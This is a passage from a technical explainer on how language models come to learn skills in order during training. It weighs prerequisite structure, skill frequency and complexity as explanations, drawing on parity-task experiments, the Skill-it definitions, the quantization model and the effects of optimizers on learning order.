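# Prerequisite structure among skills as an explanation of the order in which language models learn

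## Skills, checkpoints and learning order

The learning order of a language model is the sequence in which skills appear during training. Copying a string of letters tends to come early and multi-step arithmetic late. Knowing what determines this order could help researchers choose training data and predict what a half-trained model will learn next. One explanation is that a late skill uses earlier skills as parts, so a model can learn it, or learn it efficiently, only after learning those parts. Two rival explanations don't require this dependence. Late skills may be rarer in the training data, or they may be inherently harder.

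### From next-token training to an acquisition time

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really does come next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error, as Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, set it out, is the cross-entropy loss. For one token it comes to

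$$\ell_i = -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_i$ for the correct token at position $i$. Take a text that begins "Yesterday she ran, and today she is" and goes on with "running". A model that gives "running" a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 on that token. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The average over a great many tokens is the loss curve that developers watch during training.

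Gradient descent lowers that average in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of text, computes the gradient $g_t$ (the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t,$$

with $\eta$, the learning rate, setting the length of the step. Nobody hands the model a list of skills. It learns to form gerunds because a model that can form them predicts some passages better. And because the gradient is an average over the whole batch, passages that call for gerunds influence the weights only in proportion to their share of the text.

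A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Most developers publish only the last one, which can't show the order in which the model learned its skills. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) were an early exception. For *Pythia*, they trained 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on about 300 billion tokens each, and released 154 checkpoints per model. They saved one before training began, ten at doubling intervals over the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Models of all sizes were trained on their data in the same order, so researchers can look up exactly what text a model had seen by each checkpoint. *Olmo 3* (2025) also provides the checkpoints and data from every stage of training.

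Researchers can score each checkpoint on a set of skills. A skill here is a unit of behaviour that a model can learn from an associated part of the data and that a researcher can score separately. The definition comes from *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023). It also requires that training on some of the associated data improve the model, on average, on the rest of it. This requirement is loose enough that Spanish question generation and predicting the text of tax court rulings both qualify.

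In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) study much smaller skills. Their 91 tasks include copying (given gTpigTHK, write gTpigTHK), forming a gerund (given "run", write "running") and forming a gerund in capitals (given "run", write "RUNNING"). The last is a composite skill because they defined it as two simpler component skills in sequence, forming the gerund and then capitalising it. They gave each checkpoint the same questions and counted only exact matches as correct. A skill's acquisition time, which they call its emergence time, is the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a fixed threshold, such as 80%.

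This measure is coarse. Liu and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per model, tens of billions of tokens apart in the longer runs, so two skills that cross the threshold between the same two checkpoints count as tied. The copying task has only 20 items, so one lucky answer raises the score by five percentage points, compared with about 0.6 points on the gerund task, which has 179. Exact matching also penalises long answers. If a model gets each token right with an independent probability of 0.9, it passes an 80% threshold on one-token answers but scores only 73% on three-token answers. Tokenizers commonly split capitalised words into more tokens than lower-case ones, so "RUNNING" may cross the threshold later than "running" because of its length rather than the difficulty of the skill.

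### Separate jumps under a smooth average

The invented numbers below illustrate a learning order. Each row is a checkpoint, and each entry is an accuracy in per cent.

| Tokens so far | Copying | Gerund | Gerund in capitals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 billion | 90 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 60 billion | 96 | 9 | 0 | 35 |
| 80 billion | 99 | 84 | 3 | 62 |
| 100 billion | 99 | 93 | 12 | 68 |
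| 120 billion | 99 | 96 | 84 | 93 |

At a threshold of 80%, the acquisition times are 40, 80 and 120 billion tokens, and the learning order is copying, gerund, gerund in capitals. Each skill arrives in one jump, but the average in the last column rises throughout. Someone who saw only that column would have trouble guessing that the model had learned three separate skills, let alone which ones. A careful reader can still make out the steps when there are three skills, but with thousands, each arriving at its own time, the average would look like a smooth slope.

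In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured how much averaging over tasks blurs abrupt drops in loss. In a controlled experiment, they trained a network on 64 small artificial tasks that appeared in the data at different rates. The loss on each task dropped abruptly at a different time, while the weighted average over all 64 fell smoothly. The decline in the average was 22.6 times broader than the decline for the median task.

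A single prediction may also draw on several skills, in which case its loss curve is a sum of jumps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped its individual predictions by the shape of their loss curves. This recovered the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a digit, which appeared only when they also split each change in loss by the direction in which the weights were moving.

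A smooth loss curve need not be made up of sudden jumps in individual skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared Pythia models of different sizes token by token. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens in natural text depend on many skills at once. Gradual improvement in a single skill would produce much the same curves, though, so we can't tell from the loss alone which explanation is right. This is a good reason to score skills separately, without assuming that the scores will show clear jumps.

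### Three explanations and why they overlap

Suppose the order in the table is real. Why does the gerund in capitals come last?

The frequency explanation is that models learn some skills late because those skills are rare in the training data. A skill's frequency is the share of training examples that require it, and a rare skill gets a small share of each update to the weights. Michaud and colleagues built on this idea in their 2023 model, in which the network learns skills in order of how much they reduce the loss. If every skill gives the same benefit per use, the network learns the most frequent skills first.

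The complexity explanation is that late skills are harder, so they would take longer to learn even if the data contained as many examples of them as of early skills.

The prerequisite explanation is that models learn some skills later because those skills depend on earlier ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) state a strong form of this in *On the creation of narrow AI*, where some skills can be learned only after more primitive ones. In a weaker form, the earlier skill only reduces the training needed to learn the later one.

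Under the complexity explanation, a skill's difficulty is fixed, whereas under the prerequisite explanation it falls once the model has learned the right earlier skill. In an example from Minniti and colleagues, a network must compute $x^8$. Learning the function directly may be very hard, but a network that has already learned to square a number has an easier route, because squaring three times in a row gives $x^2$, then $x^4$, then $x^8$. The function's complexity is the same in both cases, but its conditional complexity, which is how hard it is to learn given what the model can already do, is lower for the network that can square.

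In ordinary data, the three explanations nearly always predict the same order. Chen and colleagues, who mainly propose a method for choosing training data by skill, give figures that show why. In Natural Instructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions, Spanish makes up 5% of the data and question generation 4%, but Spanish question generation makes up only 0.2%.

That last figure is what one would expect if the two categories overlapped at random, since 5% of 4% is 0.2%. A composite skill that lies where two categories overlap can't be more common than either of them, and it will usually be much rarer. Spanish question generation is 20 times rarer than question generation and 25 times rarer than Spanish. If training time grew in inverse proportion to frequency, and nothing else mattered, it would take 20 to 25 times as long to learn as the broader skills, even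 if none of these skills depended on another. It is also more complex on most accounts, because it combines two requirements, and the two broader skills are obvious candidates for its prerequisites. Frequency, complexity and prerequisite structure therefore all predict that it will be learned last.

Liu and colleagues report that most of the composite tasks they tracked across public models were learned after their components. The frequency of a skill, its complexity or the availability of its components could each explain this order. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary one factor while holding the other two fixed. This is hard to do with web text, because it has no labels showing which passages require a gerund in capitals, and there is no agreed way to compare the complexity of capitalising a word with that of translating it.

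### The parity task

For this reason much of the controlled work uses an artificial problem in which the experimenter decides all three. The input is a string of $n$ bits, each 0 or 1 at random. Some $k$ of the positions matter, and the learner isn't told which. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at those hidden positions are 1, and 0 if an even number are:

$$y = \Big(\sum_{i \in S} x_i\Big) \bmod 2,$$

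where $S$ is the set of hidden positions. Here is a string of ten bits.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 7, and the bits there are 1, 1 and 0. Two of them are 1, an even number, so the answer is 0. Flipping bit 7 would change the answer to 1, but flipping bit 3 would not affect it.

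The task is hard because a nearly correct guess scores no better than chance. A learner that has found positions 2 and 5 but missed position 7 answers correctly only when bit 7 is 0, which is half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that unless the guessed set is exactly right, its answers have zero correlation with the true ones, so accuracy gives no hint as to which of the guessed positions are correct.

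The number of candidate sets grows very fast. With 50 input bits, there are 19,600 ways to choose three hidden positions and nearly 16 million ways to choose six. Barak and colleagues trained a wide range of networks in the ordinary way on small versions of the problem (up to 30 bits, up to four of them hidden). The number of steps the networks needed grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$. Known lower bounds for gradient descent with a constant level of noise have the same form, so a better network wouldn't remove the difficulty.

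In Barak and colleagues' experiments, error stayed at chance level for a long time and then dropped suddenly. They showed that the network was gradually strengthening its response to the hidden bits during this time, but neither loss nor accuracy reflected this. An acquisition time therefore marks when a skill becomes visible in the score, and the learning behind it may have started long before.

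A single parity problem represents only one skill, so Michaud and colleagues (2023) combined many by putting a row of control bits, one for each subtask, in front of the string. Each example had a single control bit switched on, which selected the hidden positions whose parity determined the answer. They could set the frequency of each skill by choosing how often to switch on its control bit. Their main experiment had 500 subtasks, each with three hidden positions among 100 bits. The frequencies followed a power law, with the tenth subtask appearing about 25 times less often than the first.

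In a 2025 paper, Michaud and colleagues added composition by allowing several control bits to be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the selected positions together. A second skill might have hidden positions 1, 4 and 9. In the string above, those bits are 0, 0 and 1, so its answer is 1. The composite of the two skills covers six positions, three of which hold a 1, so its answer is also 1. One can find that answer by counting the 1s across all six positions or by adding the two component answers, 0 and 1, which gives an odd sum. In this setting, the experimenter knows exactly what the components of a skill are, how often each one occurs and how many bits it depends on. The experimenter can also make a composite as common as its parts, or drop the parts from the data and keep the composite.

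Michaud and colleagues call their composite parity task "fairly contrived" and leave open how far similarly strong effects occur in real-world tasks. One especially important difference seems to be that partial skill usually helps a model predict text, whereas a learner that has two of three hidden bits in a parity task gains nothing. A language model that has worked out that some "-ing" word comes next, for example, already predicts better, even if it doesn't know which word. Parity experiments can show that networks are able to learn in a strict order of dependence, but they probably exaggerate how sharp the steps are and how completely one skill can block another.

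## What it means for one skill to be a prerequisite of another

The claim that a model needs the gerund before it can learn the gerund in capitals can mean at least four things. It may mean that someone built the harder task from the easier one, that practice on gerunds lets the model learn the capitalised form with less training, or that the model can't learn the two in the opposite order. It may also mean that the trained network forms "running" as a step in producing "RUNNING". Researchers use the word "prerequisite" for all of these, and an experiment that establishes one may not establish the others.

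Chen and colleagues take the idea from educational psychology, where Robert Gagné began to study what he called learning hierarchies in the 1960s. In a recorded lecture, *Teaching Intellectual Skills* (c. 1970), he gives the example of a child learning to add two-place numbers, who must be able to add one-place numbers and to carry. Gagné finds these skills by analysing the task. He then says that the child couldn't learn the new skill without them, will learn it rapidly with them, and will use them as part of it. All three claims may well be true at once for a child doing sums.

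In *Learning Hierarchies*, Gagné (1968) described a study in which people had to work out formulas for the sums of number series. He repeatedly asked what a learner would already need to be able to do to learn each task from verbal instructions alone, and identified nine subordinate skills. He tested seven learners, taught each the skills they lacked, and then explained the final task without letting them practise it. Six of the seven could do it. He describes no comparison group that spent the same time on something else, so we can't tell how much of the success came from those particular skills.

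Some of the nine also had no logical connection with number series. One was finding a numeral in a table from the letters of its row and column, which learners needed because they had to read the series from a table. Gagné did not think everyone had to follow the hierarchy, since some learners could skip a step or use a skill from a quite different subject instead.

### Four definitions

Let A be the candidate prerequisite and B the later skill.

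A is a prerequisite of B *by construction* if the designer of B specified it as a combination that includes A. Liu and colleagues use the word this way. They define one task as forming a verb's gerund and then capitalising it, so forming the gerund is a prerequisite of that task before anyone has trained a model. They call this "design-level" structure and say explicitly that it is not a claim about the model's internals. The relation is certain, but it depends on how one describes the task. A model could instead capitalise "run" first and then add "NING", without ever producing "running" in lower case.

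In one sense, skill A is a prerequisite of skill B if practising A reduces the training needed to learn B. Chen and colleagues make this idea precise in Definition 2.2. Their definition of a skill (Definition 2.1) ties it to its own data.

This second definition draws an arrow from A to B if learning B from an equal mix of A and B data takes no more data than learning it from B data alone. Learning B means bringing the average loss on unseen B examples down to some chosen value $\varepsilon$. If $N_{B}(\varepsilon)$ is the number of examples needed with B data alone and $N_{A+B}(\varepsilon)$ the number needed with the mix, then

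$$A \to B \quad \text{if} \quad N_{A+B}(\varepsilon) \le N_{B}(\varepsilon).$$

The arrows form a skill graph. Chen and colleagues use the term "ordered skill set" only when the graph has some, but not all, of the possible arrows.

Minniti and colleagues define a prerequisite *by necessity*. On a particular learning route, A is a prerequisite of B if the network, given its current state and the data, cannot acquire B before A. At any moment, the skills the network can learn are those whose prerequisites it already has. They give a separate rule, combining frequency and conditional complexity, for which of these skills it learns next.

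If skill A is a prerequisite of skill B, then a network trained on the same data but somehow prevented from acquiring A cannot acquire B. This claim has to cover runs that didn't happen, because in a single run, with the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, it is trivially true that no skill could have appeared earlier than it did. Without those other runs, "prerequisite" would mean only that A came first. In practice, "cannot" has to mean "cannot within some training budget", since nobody can train a network forever.

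Finally, A is a prerequisite *by use* if the trained network uses its machinery for A to compute B. One can test this by checking that some internal state carries A's result while the network computes B, and that changing this state changes the answer to B accordingly. This is a property of one checkpoint, so it doesn't establish which skill the network learned first or whether it could have learned B some other way.

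### What Skill-it's definition counts

Definition 2.2 is the only one of the four that gives a measurement procedure, but its phrase "amount of data" is ambiguous. Only half the examples in the equal mix are B examples, so the amount could include all the examples or only those for B. Chen and colleagues evidently mean the total, because they contrast their rule with that of another project, TaskWeb, which tests whether *additional* A data helps B. But in the appendix on how they built their graphs for two artificial tasks, they count only the B data, and they require the amount to be less, while the definition uses "no more than".

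The invented figures below show how much this changes. B alone takes 1,000 examples to learn.

| An A example helps with B | Total examples in the mix | B examples in the mix | Total is no more than 1,000 | B examples are fewer than 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | 2,000 | 1,000 | no arrow | no arrow |
| less than a B example | 1,600 | 800 | no arrow | arrow |
| as much as a B example | 1,000 | 500 | arrow (tie) | arrow |
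| more than a B example | 700 | 350 | arrow | arrow |

Definition 2.2 is very demanding if we count A and B examples together, because an A example then has to be at least as useful for learning B as a B example is. A skill that cuts the B data needed by a fifth gets no arrow, although most people would say that it helps. It would get one if we counted only B examples, but the definition would then have to require "less" data rather than "no more than". Otherwise, a completely useless skill would also count as a prerequisite, since B would still need the same 1,000 examples.

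An experiment by Chen and colleagues falls in this gap. They used an artificial reasoning task called LEGO, in which each variable takes its value from another, as in "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y". Each skill is finding the value at one position in the reasoning. In a branching version, a model needed 2,100 training steps to reach the target loss on skill 4 when it trained on that skill alone, and 2,700 when half its examples came from skill 2. If all training steps count, there is no arrow from skill 2 to skill 4. But the mixed run contained only 1,350 steps' worth of skill 4 examples, fewer than the 2,100 needed without skill 2, so there is an arrow under the appendix's wording.

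A tie also produces an arrow under Definition 2.2. Suppose we split the data for a single skill at random into two halves, A and B. Their examples are interchangeable, so learning B takes as much data from the mix as from B alone, and the definition puts an arrow in each direction. Chen and colleagues accept this, and give a random partition as an example of a graph with every arrow present. They see little to gain from choosing data by skill in such a case. Because ties count, an arrow alone doesn't show that one skill builds on another. In real measurements exact ties are rare, and random variation between runs decides whether a near tie produces an arrow.

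Arrows can also run both ways between different skills. In the branching version of LEGO, two variables can take their values from the same parent, and training on both improved both, although neither value is needed to work out the other. Liu and colleagues describe the graphs in *Skill-it!* as acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, but Definition 2.2 doesn't rule out loops. A loop can't be read as an order of learning, because each skill would have to come before the other.

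The choice of the target loss $\varepsilon$ also matters. Suppose that with B data alone the loss falls to 0.5 after 1,000 examples and to 0.01 after 3,000, while with the mix it reaches 0.5 after 600 and 0.01 only after 3,400. Then there is an arrow from A to B if the target is 0.5, but not if it is 0.01. This could easily happen if learning A helps with the basics of B but not the fine points. For LEGO and for addition, Chen and colleagues set the target at 0.01 and drew no arrow if the mixed run failed to reach it in 6,000 steps, even if the loss was still falling.

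The arrows hold only for a given starting model. Chen and colleagues started with language models already trained on ordinary text. A model that can already do A may gain nothing from more practice on it, and the graph will then have no arrow from A to B, even if the model relies heavily on A to do B. Their graphs therefore show which extra practice helps a given model now, and can miss skills it needed earlier.

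### The tens digit that helps the ones digit

The addition experiment shows how much the amount of training a skill needs can differ from what the logic of the task suggests. Chen and colleagues gave a model two three-digit numbers and asked for one digit of the sum, treating each digit as a separate skill. For 106 + 071, the ones digit is 7, which depends only on the 6 and the 1. In general, the tens digit may also depend on a carry from the ones column. An analysis like Gagné's would therefore put the ones digit first.

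Training on an equal mix of ones-digit and tens-digit questions reduced the loss on the ones digit to 0.01 in 32% fewer steps than training on ones-digit questions alone. Because only half of the mixed examples concerned the ones digit, the model needed about a third as many ones-digit examples. This makes the tens digit a prerequisite of the ones digit, and the effect is large whether measured in steps or in ones-digit examples.

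Chen and colleagues don't establish why tens-digit examples help the model learn the ones digit. One plausible reason is that both skills require adding two digits and dropping any carry out of the column, so practice in one column helps with the other. The tens-digit questions may also teach the model how to read the prompt, or that the answer is always a single digit. In each case, the tens-digit skill helps without being a component of the ones-digit skill. The result also doesn't show that the model learned the tens digit first, because the test in Definition 2.2 mixes the two kinds of example from the start and doesn't measure which skill the model acquires earlier.

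### Cases where the definitions disagree

Suppose a model has seen "run" with "RUNNING" and "sing" with "SINGING" often enough to memorise both pairs. It can then pass a test on those verbs without forming "running" or "singing" as an intermediate step. Forming the gerund is still a prerequisite by construction, but the model didn't have to learn it first and may have gained nothing from practising it. Testing the model on verbs whose capitalised gerunds never occurred in its training data would reveal the memorisation, but with web text it is hard to be sure that any common verb meets this condition.

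Something similar occurs in real models. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave language models two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and translating that into Spanish. They then decoded the model's internal state after each layer into the word it most resembled. When Llama 3, a model with 3 billion weights, turned "bogus" into "auténtico", the expected intermediate word was "authentic", and on this task the intermediate word generally appeared. When the model went from a film to the year its director was born, they detected no trace of the director.

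The analysis covered only examples where the model got both steps and the combination right, so the model could identify the directors. It may have represented them in a form that the decoding missed. But the direct route was more common on tasks where a roughly constant shift led from the model's vector for the input to its vector for the final answer, which gives some reason to think that the model was skipping the middle step. Both kinds of task are built from two steps, but only one kind shows signs that the model uses the result of the first step to reach the answer.

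Khandelwal and Pavlick also found that, on examples where the same model could do both steps separately, it failed at the combination 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. This doesn't count against any of the four definitions, because a prerequisite can be necessary without being enough.

When a model can learn a skill in two ways, whether it must learn another skill first can depend on the training data. Minniti and colleagues built a version of the parity task in which each "child" task combines its "parent" task's answer with the parity of two further bits, and gives 0 only if both are 1. A network can learn the child task by first learning the parent, or directly as a function of the input bits. The researchers varied only how often each task appeared in the training examples.

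When questions about the child were 1.1 times as common as questions about the parent, the networks learned the child first in none of 96 cases, pooled over three runs. They learned it first in 7 cases when its questions were twice as common, and in 73 when they were five times as common. The parent was part of the child by construction at every ratio, so the tasks alone did not determine that the parent came first at the lowest ratio.

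If a network learns the child first, that doesn't quite prove it did so without the parent. It might have located the parent's bits while learning the child, and only later connected them with the label for the parent task. At the highest ratio, however, the loss curves were more consistent with learning the child directly. A reconstruction in which the network learned each task separately was off by 0.070 bits, compared with 0.136 for one in which each child required its parent.

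Practice on A can also help with B just because the two share a format. For example, a model might need 1,000 examples to learn to answer questions about capital cities laid out as "Q:" and "A:", but only 700 if it has first practised on antonyms in the same layout. By Definition 2.2, antonyms are then a prerequisite of capital cities. An experimenter can check for this by replacing the antonyms with another task in the same layout, such as naming the colour of a fruit. If the model again needs 700 examples, the content of the antonym task did not help.

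Necessity doesn't guarantee the other three. Gagné's learners needed to read a table because of how the material was presented, but no definition of a number series mentions tables. Skill A can be necessary for skill B and yet have no arrow to it under Definition 2.2 if the model learns A easily from the B data, because A examples then only take the place of B examples in the training mix. This may be why practice on the third step of a LEGO chain did little for the fourth in Chen and colleagues' experiments, although the fourth follows directly from the third. A network might also need squaring to learn to compute $x^8$, then replace it with a faster method during further training, so that the final checkpoint no longer uses squaring.

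Conversely, a network can use skill A to perform skill B without having needed to learn A first. It may develop a mechanism while learning B and only later apply it to A, or it may learn the two skills together.

### When a prerequisite explains a late skill

A common argument for the prerequisite explanation is that models learn skill A before skill B, and that A is a prerequisite of B by construction because B contains A. But rival explanations usually predict the same order.

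In *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, Phillips and Kane (1974) arranged whole-number addition tasks in a hierarchy and tested schoolchildren on them, once in the proposed order and once in a random order. A standard statistic for transfer between neighbouring tasks supported both orders, so they concluded that the procedure was not sufficient for ordering the tasks.

To explain why B came late, one has to claim that if A had come later, B would have come later too, with B's own training examples unchanged. This is stronger than saying that B needs A. Suppose that a model acquires capitalising at 60 billion tokens and the gerund at 80 billion, and that once it has both it needs another 40 billion to learn the gerund in capitals. If neither component can be missing, then

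$$T_{\text{composite}} = \max(60, 80) + 40 = 120 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

If the model learned the gerund 10 billion tokens later, it would learn the composite at 130 billion tokens. Learning to capitalise 10 billion tokens later would not delay the composite, because the model would still learn to capitalise before it learned the gerund. Both components are necessary, but only the gerund's timing helps to explain when the composite appeared. It does not explain the 40 billion tokens between the gerund and the composite, which may well be due to the composite being rare. A skill can therefore have a true prerequisite and still be learned late mostly because it is rare.

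The weaker form of the explanation, in which A only speeds up the learning of B, predicts a smaller shift. Suppose the model learns the composite at half speed until it has learned the gerund, and at full speed afterwards. If the composite takes 80 billion tokens at full speed and the model learns the gerund at 80 billion, it is halfway through learning the composite at that point and finishes at 120 billion. Delaying the gerund by 10 billion tokens moves the composite to 125 billion. If the model never learns the gerund, it still learns the composite, at 160 billion. If the composite were late only because it is rare or complex, the model would learn it at 120 billion in every case.

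The delay must affect A without changing the other causes of B's timing. Lowering the learning rate would probably delay both skills, so it would not show whether one depends on the other. Removing lower-case gerund examples is better, provided that the number of capitalised gerunds stays the same and other text with a similar format replaces the removed examples. Even then, one has to check that the model learned the gerund skill later. If it can learn gerunds from the capitalised examples, removing the lower-case ones may hardly delay that skill, and unchanged timing for the composite skill would be little evidence about whether it depends on the gerund skill.

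## Frequency and complexity as explanations that need no prerequisites

The frequency and complexity explanations each have a mathematical theory behind them. Differences in either frequency or complexity can produce a staggered learning order that looks much like one caused by prerequisites, even among skills that don't depend on one another.

### Rare skills take longer

The simplest theory of frequency is the quantization model. Michaud and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to explain why the loss of language models falls so regularly as developers scale them up. They make three assumptions. Skills are discrete, so a network has either learned a given skill or it hasn't. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Finally, the frequencies of the skills follow a power law. If $k$ is a skill's rank, counting from the most frequent,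 the share of examples that call for it is

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

for some positive number $\alpha$.

In the basic version of the model, each example calls for a single skill and all skills are equally useful on the examples that need them, so the network learns them in order of frequency. After it has learned the first $n$ skills, the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others, which is roughly $n^{-\alpha}$. This is the regular decline in loss that the model was meant to explain.

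To predict learning times, we must also assume that the number of training steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. This is plausible because the gradient is an average over the batch. If the most frequent skill takes $T$ steps, the $k$-th most frequent takes $T k^{\alpha+1}$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the value in the main experiment, the second skill takes 2.6 times as long as the first, the tenth 25 times and the hundredth about 630 times. None of these times depends on whether the network has learned any other skill.

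When training repeats a limited set of examples many times, Michaud and colleagues assume instead that a network can learn a skill only if the set contains some minimum number of examples of it. If the set has a million examples and the minimum is 1,000, the network would never learn a skill that fewer than one example in a thousand calls for. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this version of the argument to explain why the benefit of a larger model should depend on the amount of distinct text, since repeating the same text adds no new rare skills to learn.

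Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on their 500 parity subtasks, which all had three hidden bits so that complexity was equal. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, but learned the rare ones sooner than expected. Learning time grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ rather than $p_k^{-1}$. At that rate, a subtask ten times rarer than another takes about 6.5 times as long to learn, and the tenth subtask takes about 14 times as long as the first rather than 25 times. They left explaining the discrepancy to later work.

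Michaud and colleagues have weaker evidence from language. Since nobody can look up how often web text requires a skill, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients, because predictions that use the same mechanism should tend to push the same weights in the same direction. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, where the scaling of the loss implied 1.08, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the parity data, where they had set the true exponent to 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1. Group size also indicates only how often a model uses a skill, so it doesn't show when the model learned it.

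They also doubted their own assumption that skills are independent, and suggested that a graph of dependencies might make more sense.

### An exact learning curve for independent skills

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the learning curve of each skill where the quantization model assumes a jump. Their simplified network has the skills built in. For each skill $k$ there is a function $g_k$ that gives the right parity, written as 1 or −1, on examples of that skill and gives 0 on all others. The output is

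$$f = \sum_k a_k b_k\, g_k,$$

and training only has to bring each product $a_k b_k$ up to a target value $S$. The two weights $a_k$ and $b_k$ stand in for two layers of a real network.

Call the product $R_k$, the strength of the skill. The gradient for $a_k$ is proportional to $b_k$ and the gradient for $b_k$ is proportional to $a_k$, so growth in either weight speeds up the other. If the two start out equal, then with learning rate $\eta$

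$$\frac{dR_k}{dt} = 2\eta\, p_k R_k (S - R_k).$$

The strength grows slowly while it is small, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the target. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve:

$$\frac{R_k(t)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right) e^{-2\eta\, p_k S t}}.$$

Frequency and time appear only as the product $p_k t$, so a skill that is ten times rarer follows the same curve but takes ten times as long. Suppose two skills start at 1% of full strength and one is ten times as common as the other. When the common skill reaches 90%, the rare one is still at about 2%, and on a plot it would seem not to have changed. No example belongs to two skills, so the equation for one skill doesn't contain the strength of any other, and the delay is entirely due to frequency.

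A real network has to find the hidden bits first, which takes longer. Nam and colleagues allowed for this with a single constant, which they fitted to a two-layer network learning one skill. With the constant fixed, they predicted when a network would acquire each of five skills that it learned together, the rarest about 13 times less frequent than the most common. The predicted curves matched the real ones well, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, gave an equivalent result. This is good evidence that frequency alone can make a network learn equally complex, independent skills at different times. The experiment left out everything else that might matter, so it can't show how much of the order in which language models learn skills is due to frequency.

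Later work has kept the idea that frequency matters. Minniti and colleagues, for instance, found a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and acquisition time across their 64 independent parity tasks. But later work has also changed the theory. Minniti and colleagues let the difficulty of a skill depend on what the network can already do, and others showed that the delay for a rare skill depends heavily on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

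### Why a rare skill may start when a common one finishes

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity tasks with frequencies of 1 and 0.1. Progress on the rare task became rapid only after the network had finished learning the common one, which they call the Domino effect. The rare task took about twice as long as the common one, although its ten times weaker gradient might suggest it would take ten times as long.

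The proposed explanation lies in the optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight by an amount proportional to its gradient. Sign gradient descent (SignGD) uses only the gradient's sign and moves every weight by the same fixed amount. Suppose the common skill contributes 0.9 to a weight's gradient and the rare skill contributes −0.1. The total is 0.8, so SignGD moves the weight in the direction that improves the common skill, and the rare skill has no influence. Once the network has nearly learned the common skill, that skill's contribution may fall to 0.01. The total is then −0.09, and the weight starts to move in the direction that improves the rare skill. The steps are the same size as before, so the rare skill takes about as long to learn as the common one did. Counting from the start of training, the network therefore takes about twice as long to finish learning the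 rare skill as it took to finish the common one.

Under SGD, the rare skill influences the weights from the start, but the updates it contributes are always small. There is therefore no reason to expect SGD to produce a ratio near 2.

To check this reasoning, Liu, Liu and colleagues built the Geometry model, which replaces the network with a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, one per weight. Each skill is a direction at right angles to the other skills, and its level is the distance the point has moved in that direction. Under SGD, the time needed to learn the rarer of two skills was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. Under SignGD, this time levelled off at about twice the learning time of the common skill, however rare the rarer skill was.

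Adam, an optimizer widely used for language models, fell between the two. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have recently been. SignGD is the special case where the estimate uses only the current gradient. With Adam's usual settings, the estimate covers roughly the last thousand steps, so it stays high for a while after the common skill's gradient has faded. This probably keeps the steps for the rare skill small.

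Michaud and colleagues trained their parity networks with Adam, so the optimizer may well be why they measured an exponent of 0.81 where they expected 1. Liu, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several settings of Adam and found that the loss fell at different rates. With the settings that worked best, the rate tended to lie between those predicted by the quantization model and by a strict queue, in which the network starts learning each skill only after finishing the one before, and all skills take equally long to learn.

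### The Resource model

Their Resource model leaves out the weights and keeps only the competition between skills. Let $u_i$ be the part of skill $i$ that the network has yet to learn, which falls from 1 to 0. Then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}.$$

The numerator is the size of skill $i$'s gradient, and the denominator is the sum of all the skills' gradients, so each skill receives a share of a fixed total amount of learning. The constant $N_0$ represents the learning lost to noise.

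If we divide both sides by $p_i u_i$, the right-hand side becomes the same for every skill. It follows that $(\ln u_i)/p_i$ is also the same for every skill. The difference in this value between any two skills therefore stays at zero throughout training, and that difference is the model's conserved quantity. In other words, what is left of skill $j$ can be read off from what is left of skill $i$:

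$$u_j = u_i^{\,p_j/p_i}.$$

For two skills with frequencies 1 and 0.1, a frequency-based model gives $u_2 = u_1^{0.1}$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the fractions of the common and rare skills left to learn. When the network has 1% of the common skill left to learn, it still has $0.01^{0.1} \approx 63\%$ of the rare skill left.

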